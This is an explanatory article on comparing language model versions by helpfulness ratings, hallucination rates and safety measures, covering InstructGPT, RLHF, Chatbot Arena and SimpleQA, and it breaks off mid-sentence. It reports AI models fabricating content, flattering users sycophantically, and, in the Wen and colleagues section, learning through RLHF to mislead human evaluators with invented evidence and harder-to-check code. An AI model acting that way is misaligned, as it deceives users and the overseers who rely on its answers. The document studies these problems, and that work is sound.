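# Helpfulness ratings, hallucination and safety: why one score misleads when language model versions are compared

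## How versions of a language model are made and compared

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Developers usually fine-tune a model, training it further on example answers or feedback to change how it behaves, and each round produces a new version. Before a new version replaces an old one, someone has to judge whether it is better, usually by measuring how useful people find its answers, how often it presents false or unsupported statements as fact (hallucination), and how often it produces harmful material. These measures can give conflicting results, as they did in 2022 with InstructGPT, the first product to which OpenAI applied its research on making models follow human intentions.

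### The InstructGPT comparison

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, a model trained on internet text, in two ways. It trained some versions only on example answers written by hired labellers. It trained others, called InstructGPT, on labellers' rankings of competing answers as well. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported that labellers preferred InstructGPT's answer to that of the largest version trained only on examples in 73.4% of comparisons, give or take 2 points.

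On hallucination the order was the other way round. Labellers checked for it on what the researchers called closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where the answer should contain nothing that the supplied text lacks. In their prose Ouyang and colleagues give a rate of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3, and they leave the example-trained version to a bar chart. The missing number appears in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the post of January 2022 that announced the models. It combines results across model sizes:

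| Measure | GPT-3 | Trained on examples only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, closed-domain tasks (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Appropriate for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 0.811 | 0.880 | 0.902 |

The version that labellers preferred invented material more than twice as often as the other version. The post gives InstructGPT's rate as 17.2%, while the paper gives 21%. The post does not explain the difference, but the preferred version has the higher rate with either figure.

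The test was small and narrow. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers, most comparisons got a single rating, and any two labellers agreed about 73% of the time. The test set had 3,196 prompts, and labellers marked 11.8% of test prompts as closed-domain, or roughly 377 if both figures describe the same set. Chance alone would rarely produce a 9.4-point gap on a sample of that size (the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points), so the test's narrowness is a bigger concern than its size. The prompts came from customers trying OpenAI's models in a web interface, almost all were in English, and the hallucination check covered only tasks with a supplied text.

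TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that can lead a model to repeat common myths, instead favours InstructGPT. However, Ouyang and colleagues note in their acknowledgements that the automatic scoring overstated the gains from preference training. They also ran the questions with worked examples and an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain. Under that prompt, the largest example-trained version gave a true answer 85% of the time and InstructGPT 61%, but 21% and 32% of their answers, respectively, were both true and informative. Most of the example-trained version's true answers were therefore uninformative.

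For the final evaluation, OpenAI told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness on most tasks, except when an answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful in a low-stakes setting. The labellers may well have marked InstructGPT down wherever they noticed it had made something up. The overall win rate (the share of paired comparisons that a version wins) would still have looked much the same, because only about one prompt in eight posed a closed-domain task, in which the answer should use only information given in the prompt.

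### From pretraining to a version

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. The developer trains a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing, mostly from the internet. The resulting model has learned a great deal but does not reliably answer questions. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it responded with similar requests, such as to explain gravity or relativity to a six-year-old.

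Supervised fine-tuning means training a model further on examples. OpenAI's labellers wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them.

Fine-tuning on preferences asks labellers to judge answers instead of writing them. For each of some 33,000 prompts, OpenAI's labellers ranked between four and nine answers that the models had produced. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a labeller would prefer and to express the prediction as a number. Finally they adjusted the language model by trial and error so that its answers earned a high number. The whole procedure goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In InstructGPT's case the quantity to maximise was

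$$E\left[\,r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E\left[\log \pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right].$$

$r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and each $\pi$ is the probability that a model gives to a text. $\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}$ refers to the model in training, and $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ to the example-trained model it started from. The term with $\beta$ penalises drift away from that starting point. The term with $\gamma$, computed on pretraining text, rewards the model for still predicting such text well. The researchers added it because preference training had lowered scores on standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a drop they call an "alignment tax". Truth and harm affect the formula only through $r$, to the extent that labellers' preferences reflected them. While collecting the training data,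 OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first.

Later methods simplify this process. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only individual answers labelled good or bad.

Fine-tuning takes much less computing than pretraining. By Ouyang and colleagues' figures, the two fine-tuning runs for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had taken. A developer can therefore make many versions from one pretrained model, and constantly has to choose among them. A version here is one of several releases or checkpoints (saved states of a model during training) that differ mainly in their fine-tuning. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are an early pair of releases. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, an online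 forum thread that describes OpenAI's documentation, OpenAI trained the 002 model on human-written answers and on model answers that labellers had given top marks, and the 003 model with RLHF.

Model names don't reliably indicate what has changed between versions. The InstructGPT models available to customers in 2022 were updated versions of the ones in the paper, made by a slightly different method. Within the paper, InstructGPT also differs from the version trained only on examples by more than the added preference training. The researchers trained the example-only version for 16 passes over the examples and picked its final checkpoint by the reward model's score. For InstructGPT, they started again from GPT-3, made two passes over the examples with some pretraining text mixed in, and then began preference training. Any of these differences could have contributed to the hallucination gap,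 so it can't be attributed to preference training alone based on this comparison.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025) used a cleaner design and got different results. It applied four preference methods separately to the same example-trained checkpoint of LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta. On prompts unlike those in training, the example-trained checkpoint did worst on factual accuracy, and the DPO and KTO versions did best. DPO and the older reinforcement-learning method did best on safety. So preference training does not always win approval by making answers less truthful. But the paper defines factuality on these tasks as accuracy and completeness together, so a version that gives brief answers with few made-up claims would score badly.

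### The instruments of comparison

Paired human rating is the oldest of the usual ways to compare versions. An evaluator shows a person two answers to the same prompt, records which one the person prefers, and reports a win rate. OpenAI's labellers also scored each answer from 1 to 7 and marked specific faults, such as hallucination. Ratings suit open-ended work, which was most of what OpenAI's customers wanted. Generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of prompts, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. One weakness is that the raters did not write the prompts, so, as Ouyang and colleagues concede, they could misjudge what the user wanted.

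A benchmark, such as TruthfulQA, is a fixed set of questions with a fixed scoring rule. Evaluators can run it on every checkpoint at little cost and compare results across years, as long as nobody changes the prompt or the rule. Such changes matter a good deal, as the "I have no comment" instruction showed. Benchmarks also mostly test tasks that a program can grade, which are a minority of what people ask for.

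A model judge is a language model that grades other models' answers, often against a reference answer. Janiak and colleagues used a judge about ten times the size of the models it graded, and had expert annotators grade 1,920 question-and-answer pairs by the same criteria. The judge and the annotators agreed on 98.4% of the safety gradings, and on 84.8% of the gradings of whether a refusal also offered the user a constructive alternative. The researchers caution that a higher win rate may reflect style or brevity rather than accuracy, so a judge that simply picks the better answer has the same problem as human raters.

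In a live test, the developer sends a random share of real users to the new version, then compares which answers the two groups mark as good and whether they come back. These users wrote the prompts, so they know what they wanted, but they are often poor judges of accuracy because people tend to ask about things they don't already know.

A system card is the document in which a developer publishes a model's safety and capability test results at release. It collects results from the other instruments, but the developer chooses which tests to include. The best system cards list each result separately, so that a reader can see when one measure rises while another falls.

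### Helpful, honest and harmless

Much of this measurement follows *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues adopted these three criteria a few months later. They wrote that the model should help users solve their task, should not fabricate information or mislead them, and should not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment.

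Askell and her colleagues chose the three words because they were simple and memorable and seemed to capture most of what one would want. They did not present the division as a theory, and they called the criteria "subtle and ambiguous". They expected the three to conflict and wrote that the best behaviour would involve a compromise among them. In their example, a user asks for help with something harmful, so serving the user would injure somebody else. Their definition of helpfulness already includes part of the compromise, since under it the assistant should attempt a task only if the task is not harmful.

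InstructGPT showed such conflicts. It was better at following instructions, including harmful ones. When told to complete sentences in maximally biased and offensive language, the largest InstructGPT model had an average toxicity score of 0.400, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3 and 0.256 for the version trained on examples. Helpfulness also conflicted with honesty. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise and credited "some experts" with a theory about altered states of the brain, before adding that no hard evidence supported any of this. Ouyang and colleagues chose this prompt to show the fault, and suspected that the training data contained too few questions with false premises.

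None of the three properties is easy to measure as defined. Honesty concerns whether a model's statements match what it believes, but nobody could determine GPT-3's beliefs, so the researchers measured whether its statements were true. To measure harm, they first had labellers mark answers as potentially harmful. This required too much guessing about how people would use the text, so they switched to narrower questions, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected group. Anthropic's follow-up paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), includes honesty in its definition of a good assistant but not in its title, and describes its work on honesty as only scratching the surface.

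### The case against a single score

Developers and buyers often want a single number for each version, such as a win rate or a composite score computed from several measures. The argument against relying on such a number has four premises.

1. *Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are distinct properties.* A version can gain in one and lose in another. They do overlap: a false answer is seldom much use, and Askell and her colleagues wrote harmlessness into helpfulness. The premise needs only that the overlap is partial.
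2. *Helpfulness ratings track the other two poorly.* A rater picks the better of the answers on offer, and as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, every one of them may be incorrect. How poorly ratings track truth and safety is an empirical matter, and it varies with the raters, their instructions and the prompts.
3. *Fine-tuning can move the three apart.* The InstructGPT figures suggest as much, with the reservations above. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that the conventional sequence of fine-tuning on examples and then on preferences often leads a model to state more false facts, and they traced causes to both stages.
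4. *A composite score cannot show that this has happened.* Take InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate and the 82.8% of its closed-domain answers that were free of invention, and average them: 78.1. The example-trained version gets 26.6% and 92.2%, which average to 59.4. The composite rises by almost 19 points from the one version to the other, and nobody who sees only the composite could tell that the hallucination rate has more than doubled.

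If all four premises hold, a developer who chooses between versions by a single score can release one that is less truthful or less safe than the version it replaces, and mistake it for an improvement. The arithmetic in the last premise is hard to dispute. A large gain in usefulness is sometimes worth the extra errors, but the developer needs to know the hallucination rate to judge that.

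## What a helpfulness rating measures

A helpfulness rating is a person's or a model's verdict on how good an answer is, given as a mark or as a choice between two answers. When the verdicts are choices, the win rate of version A over version B is their average:

$$W_{AB} = E_{x \sim D,\; i \sim R}\left[v_i(x, y_A, y_B)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from a collection $D$, $i$ is a rater from a pool $R$, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the answers from versions A and B. The vote $v_i$ is 1 if the rater prefers A's answer, 0 if the rater prefers B's, and ½ for a tie. As in InstructGPT's training, truth and harm affect the vote only when raters notice them and care about them.

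### From votes to points

Win rates become awkward when there are many versions. Ten versions make 45 pairs, and a version that has met only weak opponents will have a flattering average. Evaluators therefore often use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating skill from paired contests. It gives each version a strength $\beta$ and assumes that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}.$$

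A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between strengths matter, because adding 10 to every $\beta$ leaves the predicted win rates unchanged.

Leaderboards usually convert the strengths to a scale like that of Elo, the chess rating, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If A wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with B, its lead in points is

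$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A 57% win rate gives odds of 0.57/0.43, or 1.326. The logarithm of that is 0.122, so the lead is about 49 points. InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate over the example-trained version would be about 176 points. Differences in points can look more decisive than they are, because raters still prefer the other version 43% of the time when the lead is 49 points.

The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has run. If A beats B 57% of the time and B beats C 57% of the time, A leads C by 98 points and should win about 64% of their comparisons. For example, that prediction can fail if raters like A for its brevity, B for its detail and C for its warmth. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) sets out the model's assumptions: that strengths carry over between pairs in this way, that the comparisons are an unbiased sample,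 and that a chain of comparisons links every version to every other.

The resulting score depends on the raters, the prompts and the period in which the ratings were collected. OpenAI's contractors had written instructions and training, while visitors to a public website have neither. The prompts determine which strengths are tested. The period matters because the competing models change and because people used to better models may become harder to please. A score of 1,200 can therefore mean different things on different leaderboards or in different years.

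Reward models, which stand in for labellers during preference training, are usually trained with the same formula, with the reward $r$ in place of $\beta$. Anything that influences raters can therefore affect a version's behaviour as well as its score.

### Confidence and factual errors

Readers notice an answer's fluency, length and tone immediately, as well as whether it agrees with them. Checking its facts takes work, and any harm from following its advice comes after they have rated it.

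Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, estimated how much each kind of error affects a rating. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers checked these texts for ten kinds of error, and a separate group rated each text overall from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating most. Factual errors and misreporting the source text lowered it much less. The experiment gives no estimate for harm, because fewer than 1% of the texts were harmful.

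The researchers then looked at whether people notice factual errors at all. They gave the models hidden instructions to write in an authoritative or a cautious way, and asked new crowdworkers to mark factual errors, using Wikipedia or Google to check. The researchers checked a subset themselves. These are the shares of answers in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
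|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors in every style, and they ranked the three styles in the opposite order to the researchers. The researchers' own order is uncertain, because they checked only 300 answers across five styles, about 60 per style, and were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too wide for sampling error to explain. The cautious answers probably did contain fewer errors, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

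More assertive answers also got higher overall marks, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that assertiveness raises marks, since good answers may simply sound more confident. Raters also preferred longer answers, up to the length at which they became repetitive. When Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong prompt, raters marked them as less factual, even though the raters had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. A poor general impression seems to have affected their judgement of the facts.

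These experiments used models from 2023, so the error rates are out of date. Raters may well have more difficulty now, because the mistakes that remain in a better model are often harder to spot.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. It led OpenAI to withdraw an update of GPT-4o in April 2025. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether human ratings encourage it. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices.

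Any one feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of the choices the researchers had held back, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. GPT-4 labeled the answers for truthfulness, so its mistakes affect the estimate of how much people value truth.

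Sharma and colleagues also made a harder test from 266 common misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who could not look anything up, chose between an answer that argued for the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was a difficult one. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by picking each misleading answer as the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The test was still lenient in one way, because the crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and a user who does may be more pleased to hear that they are right.

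More recent work finds a smaller and less consistent effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) revisited the question in the Anthropic data and two other preference collections, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, using a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between collections. The largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate, and it is not a mistake for a rater to reward a model for agreeing with a correct user. The paper also describes two 2026 studies by Cheng and colleagues. One found that preferred answers were slightly more sycophantic across four datasets. The other found that people could prefer and trust sycophantic advice about their relationships with others.

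Personal advice is hard to rate because the user has told only one side of the story, and it may be months before anyone knows whether the advice was good.

### Persuasive wrong answers

A small bias in ratings can grow when a developer trains a model to score well on them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after preference training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. The researchers could check independently whether the answers in both tasks were correct.

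The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer, and 10 student programmers, who had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on other people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

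| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. After the models were trained with the first reading reward, people misjudged 58.5% of their answers, which is worse than chance.

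Raters' comments and the answers themselves suggest how this happened. Models already invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and some arguments defended one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, the invented evidence was more convincing and the arguments were more consistent. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied on a few simple tests, and some wrong programs passed every test the rater wrote. In one example, the program from before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the one from after training passed 26.8%, but the earlier program was easier to recognize as wrong.

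Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models got more answers right and misled people far less when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause. The findings come from small models (7 billion parameters), and three minutes is very little time to check an answer against a passage of that length. The programming result also depends on only ten raters. Still, these raters had more time and better incentives than most visitors to a public leaderboard.

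A small experiment in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is less informative than its conclusion suggests. The researchers showed 29 people explanations of how an agent behaved in a simulated search-and-rescue task and asked them to label false information or faulty reasoning. They found no significant link between actual and reported hallucinations, and concluded that people can't reliably detect them. The estimated odds ratio was 1.62, where 1 would mean that people did no better than guessing, and the reported standard error implies a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 10. The data are therefore compatible with people having no ability to detect hallucinations and with their being quite good at it.

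In interviews, some participants said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit what the agent was doing, but liked it as much as the alternative or more because it could have been right in other circumstances. A rating may therefore not reflect an error even when the rater has noticed it.

### Chatbot Arena and selective testing

Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, is the best-known public leaderboard based on preferences. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and selects the more helpful one, as *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. Hiding the names prevents a model's fame from influencing the vote, but visitors might still favor a familiar style.

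In 2024 the organisers added style control, a statistical correction for presentation. It extends the Bradley-Terry model with measures of style:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot (s_A - s_B).$$

Here $s$ holds an answer's length and the number of headings, lists and bold passages in it, and $\gamma$ is the estimated effect of each on votes. The strengths $\beta$ then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. The correction covers only features the organisers can count, so it leaves out a confident tone or agreement with the user. It can also overcorrect if good models write longer answers because the questions need them, since it then attributes some of the answers' quality to their length.

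Style control does not correct for selective testing, the main subject of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Singh and colleagues examined records of about 2 million comparisons involving 243 models and found that the Arena let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 10 private versions tested by Google between January and March 2025, and 27 by Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models.

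Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each score $\hat\beta_k$ contains some luck, because it comes from a limited number of votes, and the highest of several scores tends to be a lucky one:

$$E\left[\max(\hat\beta_1, \ldots, \hat\beta_N)\right] > E\left[\hat\beta_k\right] \quad \text{for } N \geq 2.$$

To see this in practice, the researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. The uncertainty was about 21 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. If those are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high. A 20-point advantage corresponds to a win rate of only 53%, but it could move a model up several places when many models have similar scores.

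Private versions are rarely identical, so a developer can also gain by finding the one that best suits Arena voters. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models scoring between them. It is less certain how much a developer gains by testing many versions. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, but about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

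Meta's release in April 2025 drew public attention to a related problem. The version of Llama 4 Maverick it had entered on the leaderboard was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one people could download. Singh and colleagues point out that the Arena did not guarantee that a listed version matched the public one. A reader who used the ranking to choose a model could have been relying on a different model's score.

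Developers with many entries also receive more of the visitors' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on data with different shares of Arena material. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and made both Aya models, and the paper discloses this interest. The researchers asked the organisers to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to limit how many private versions a developer may test at once.

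### Correcting a score for length

Length also affects other kinds of score. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the system card for two models that OpenAI put into ChatGPT that month, reports results from HealthBench, which scores answers about health against a list of criteria. These scores are not preference ratings, but a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, just as it has more chances to impress a rater. OpenAI therefore adjusts them:

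$$S_{\text{adjusted}} = S - k \cdot \frac{L - 2000}{500}.$$

$S$ is the original score out of 100 and $L$ is the average length of an answer in characters. The penalty $k$ differs between tests. It is 1.47 points for HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' uses. One of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 56.6 on that test with answers averaging 2,894 characters. That is 894 characters over the reference length of 2,000, so the deduction is 1.47 × 894/500, or 2.6 points, and the adjusted score is 54.0. Shorter answers than the reference length gain points by the same rule.

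The correction matters most when two versions write answers of different lengths. The next table compares GPT-5.6 Sol with an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, average length | GPT-5.6 Sol, average length | Sol's lead before adjustment | Sol's lead after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 2,775 | 2,894 | 15.9 | 15.6 |
| HealthBench | 1,922 | 1,514 | 1.2 | 3.6 |

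Adjusting for answer length hardly changes the comparison on HealthBench Professional, where both models wrote answers of similar length. The same adjustment triples the newer model's lead on HealthBench, where it wrote shorter answers, so the adjustment largely determines whether the newer model appears slightly or clearly better on that test.

OpenAI estimated the penalties by running several of its own models at different levels of verbosity, so they may not suit another developer's models. The rule also applies regardless of what the extra text contains, so an answer that adds a necessary warning loses as many points as one that adds the same amount of padding.

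### The case for ratings

People still use ratings because they cover open-ended requests that benchmarks mostly miss, such as writing a letter that suits the occasion or explaining something at the right level. Even Singh and colleagues accept that the Arena can in principle capture uses nobody had thought to test, because visitors can ask something new every day.

Ratings also partly reflect whether an answer is true. Sharma and colleagues found that truthful answers were more likely to be preferred, other things being equal, and Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered the overall rating. The effect is weak because checking facts is laborious, which suggests that raters with more time or knowledge would judge truth better.

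There is some evidence for this. In the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit, so people can evidently settle such questions when they have the time. Hosking and colleagues found that people who had first checked a text for specific errors gave overall marks that reflected those errors more closely, which is one reason to ask raters separate questions. They suggest that trained and well-paid raters would remove part of the bias, but they did not test this.

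More careful raters only partly solve the problem. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, one reward model learned from evaluators who had no time limit, yet training with it still raised the share of wrong answers that people approved from 41.0% to 65.1%. The reward model only imitated those evaluators, and the imitation may have caused the fault.

Replacing the public with specialists changes the pool $R$ in the formula at the start of this section, so the win rate estimates what specialists prefer. A doctor may mark down a reassuring answer that patients like, or prefer a technical one that patients can't follow. A developer who wants to know whether the public will enjoy using a new version still needs ratings from the public.

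## What a hallucination rate measures

People who rate answers overlook many factual errors, so evaluators also count the errors directly. A hallucination rate is the number of hallucinations divided by the number of opportunities to produce one. Evaluators define both numbers differently. The same set of answers from one OpenAI model has a hallucination rate of 26%, 33% or 54%, depending on the definition.

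### False, unsupported and misattributed statements

A statement may be false about the world, for example by giving the wrong date of birth for someone. An evaluator has to know the true date to catch the error.

A statement can also count as a hallucination because it lacks support in a text that the user supplied. If a summary of a company report adds a sales figure that isn't in the report, the figure is a hallucination even if it is correct. OpenAI's labellers checked InstructGPT's output for this kind of error, and they needed only the supplied text. Their check would not catch a false claim that a summary repeats from the report, because that requires checking the claim against the facts.

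*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test in which models must cite sources for their claims, distinguishes two further ways a reference can go wrong. A reference failure occurs when the cited work doesn't exist or the citation gets its details wrong, and a content-grounding failure occurs when the work exists but doesn't support the claim. In the example given, a model cited the real paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, for the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but that paper requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper exists would miss the mistake.

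Researchers also disagree about which errors count as hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes miscounting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". Fan and colleagues leave out reasoning errors, such as 1+1=3. *HalluLens* (2025) tests whether answers agree with Wikipedia, as a stand-in for the model's training data, and treats SimpleQA separately as a test of absolute fact.

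### The same answers, three different rates

SimpleQA is a simple example of how a hallucination rate is calculated. For *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei, Nguyen and colleagues collected 4,326 short questions, each with a single indisputable answer. A grader marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers looked for questions that were hard for GPT-4, so error rates on SimpleQA are much higher than in everyday use.

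Kalai and colleagues' paper came with a post, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), that compares two of the company's small models on SimpleQA. In the table below, the first three rows come from the post and the last three follow from them:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 75% | 26% |
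| Wrong answers out of attempted questions | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong answers out of questions not answered correctly | 99% | 33% |

A hallucination rate calculated over all questions shows how often someone who asks will get a wrong answer. Calculated over attempted questions, it shows how far to trust the model's answers. Calculated over questions the model didn't answer correctly, it shows how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

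All three rates favour the newer model here, but they can move in opposite directions. Suppose a version gets 20 questions out of 100 right, gets 40 wrong and abstains on 40. Its successor makes the same 40 mistakes but correctly answers 30 of the questions on which the old version abstained. Wrong answers stay at 40% of all questions, but fall from 67% to 44% of attempted questions and rise from 50% to 80% of questions not answered correctly. A developer could truthfully report that the hallucination rate had fallen, risen or stayed the same.

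Accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right, puts o4-mini ahead by two points. Whether that makes it the better model depends on the cost of errors. Let a right answer be worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. Per 100 questions, o4-mini comes out ahead only if

$$24 - 75L > 22 - 26L, \quad\text{so}\quad L < \frac{2}{49} \approx 0.04.$$

For every 100 questions, switching from gpt-5-thinking-mini to o4-mini would give two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. The switch would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did less than about 4% as much harm as a right answer did good. The published figures are whole percentages, so the exact threshold could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%. Wrong answers might do that little harm to someone collecting guesses for a crossword, who can check each one against the grid.

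If an error loses as many points as a right answer gains, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0, higher than both models.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reports incorrect reference answers, repeated questions and an uneven choice of topics in SimpleQA, and provides a corrected set of 1,000 questions. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3% of the original questions are faulty. They also report that GPT-5 in thinking mode reaches 95.1% accuracy when it can search the web. SimpleQA is therefore now mainly a test of what a model can recall without searching.

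### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models hallucinate because training leaves gaps in what they have learned and because most tests reward guessing.

They begin with the errors that arise in pretraining. Any pretrained model can also serve as a classifier: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

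$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often the classifier is wrong on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. It is small for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates. The term $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small.

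No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so the classifier does badly on obscure people, and the model must therefore make errors about them. In a simplified setting, the proof implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A finished product need not make such errors. For example, a database that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

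Later training could in principle teach a model to abstain where its knowledge has gaps, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none, so even a 1-in-365 guess at a birthday raises the expected score. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but its scoring guide may still place an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. Developers choose training data, methods and checkpoints partly by these scores. The researchers argue that a few extra hallucination tests won't remove the incentive to guess as long as the main benchmarks reward it.

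The mathematics is simple, but how much these scores influence developers is less certain. OpenAI accepts in its post that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. It also released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half of SimpleQA, when most leaderboards still rewarded guessing. Human ratings, like accuracy scores, reward guessing over abstaining, since Hosking and colleagues found that refusing a reasonable request lowered a rating more than a factual error did. Changing how benchmarks treat abstention would not remove that incentive.

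### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose to add a confidence target $t$ to the instructions for each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs $t/(1-t)$. With probability $p$ of being right, answering is better than abstaining when

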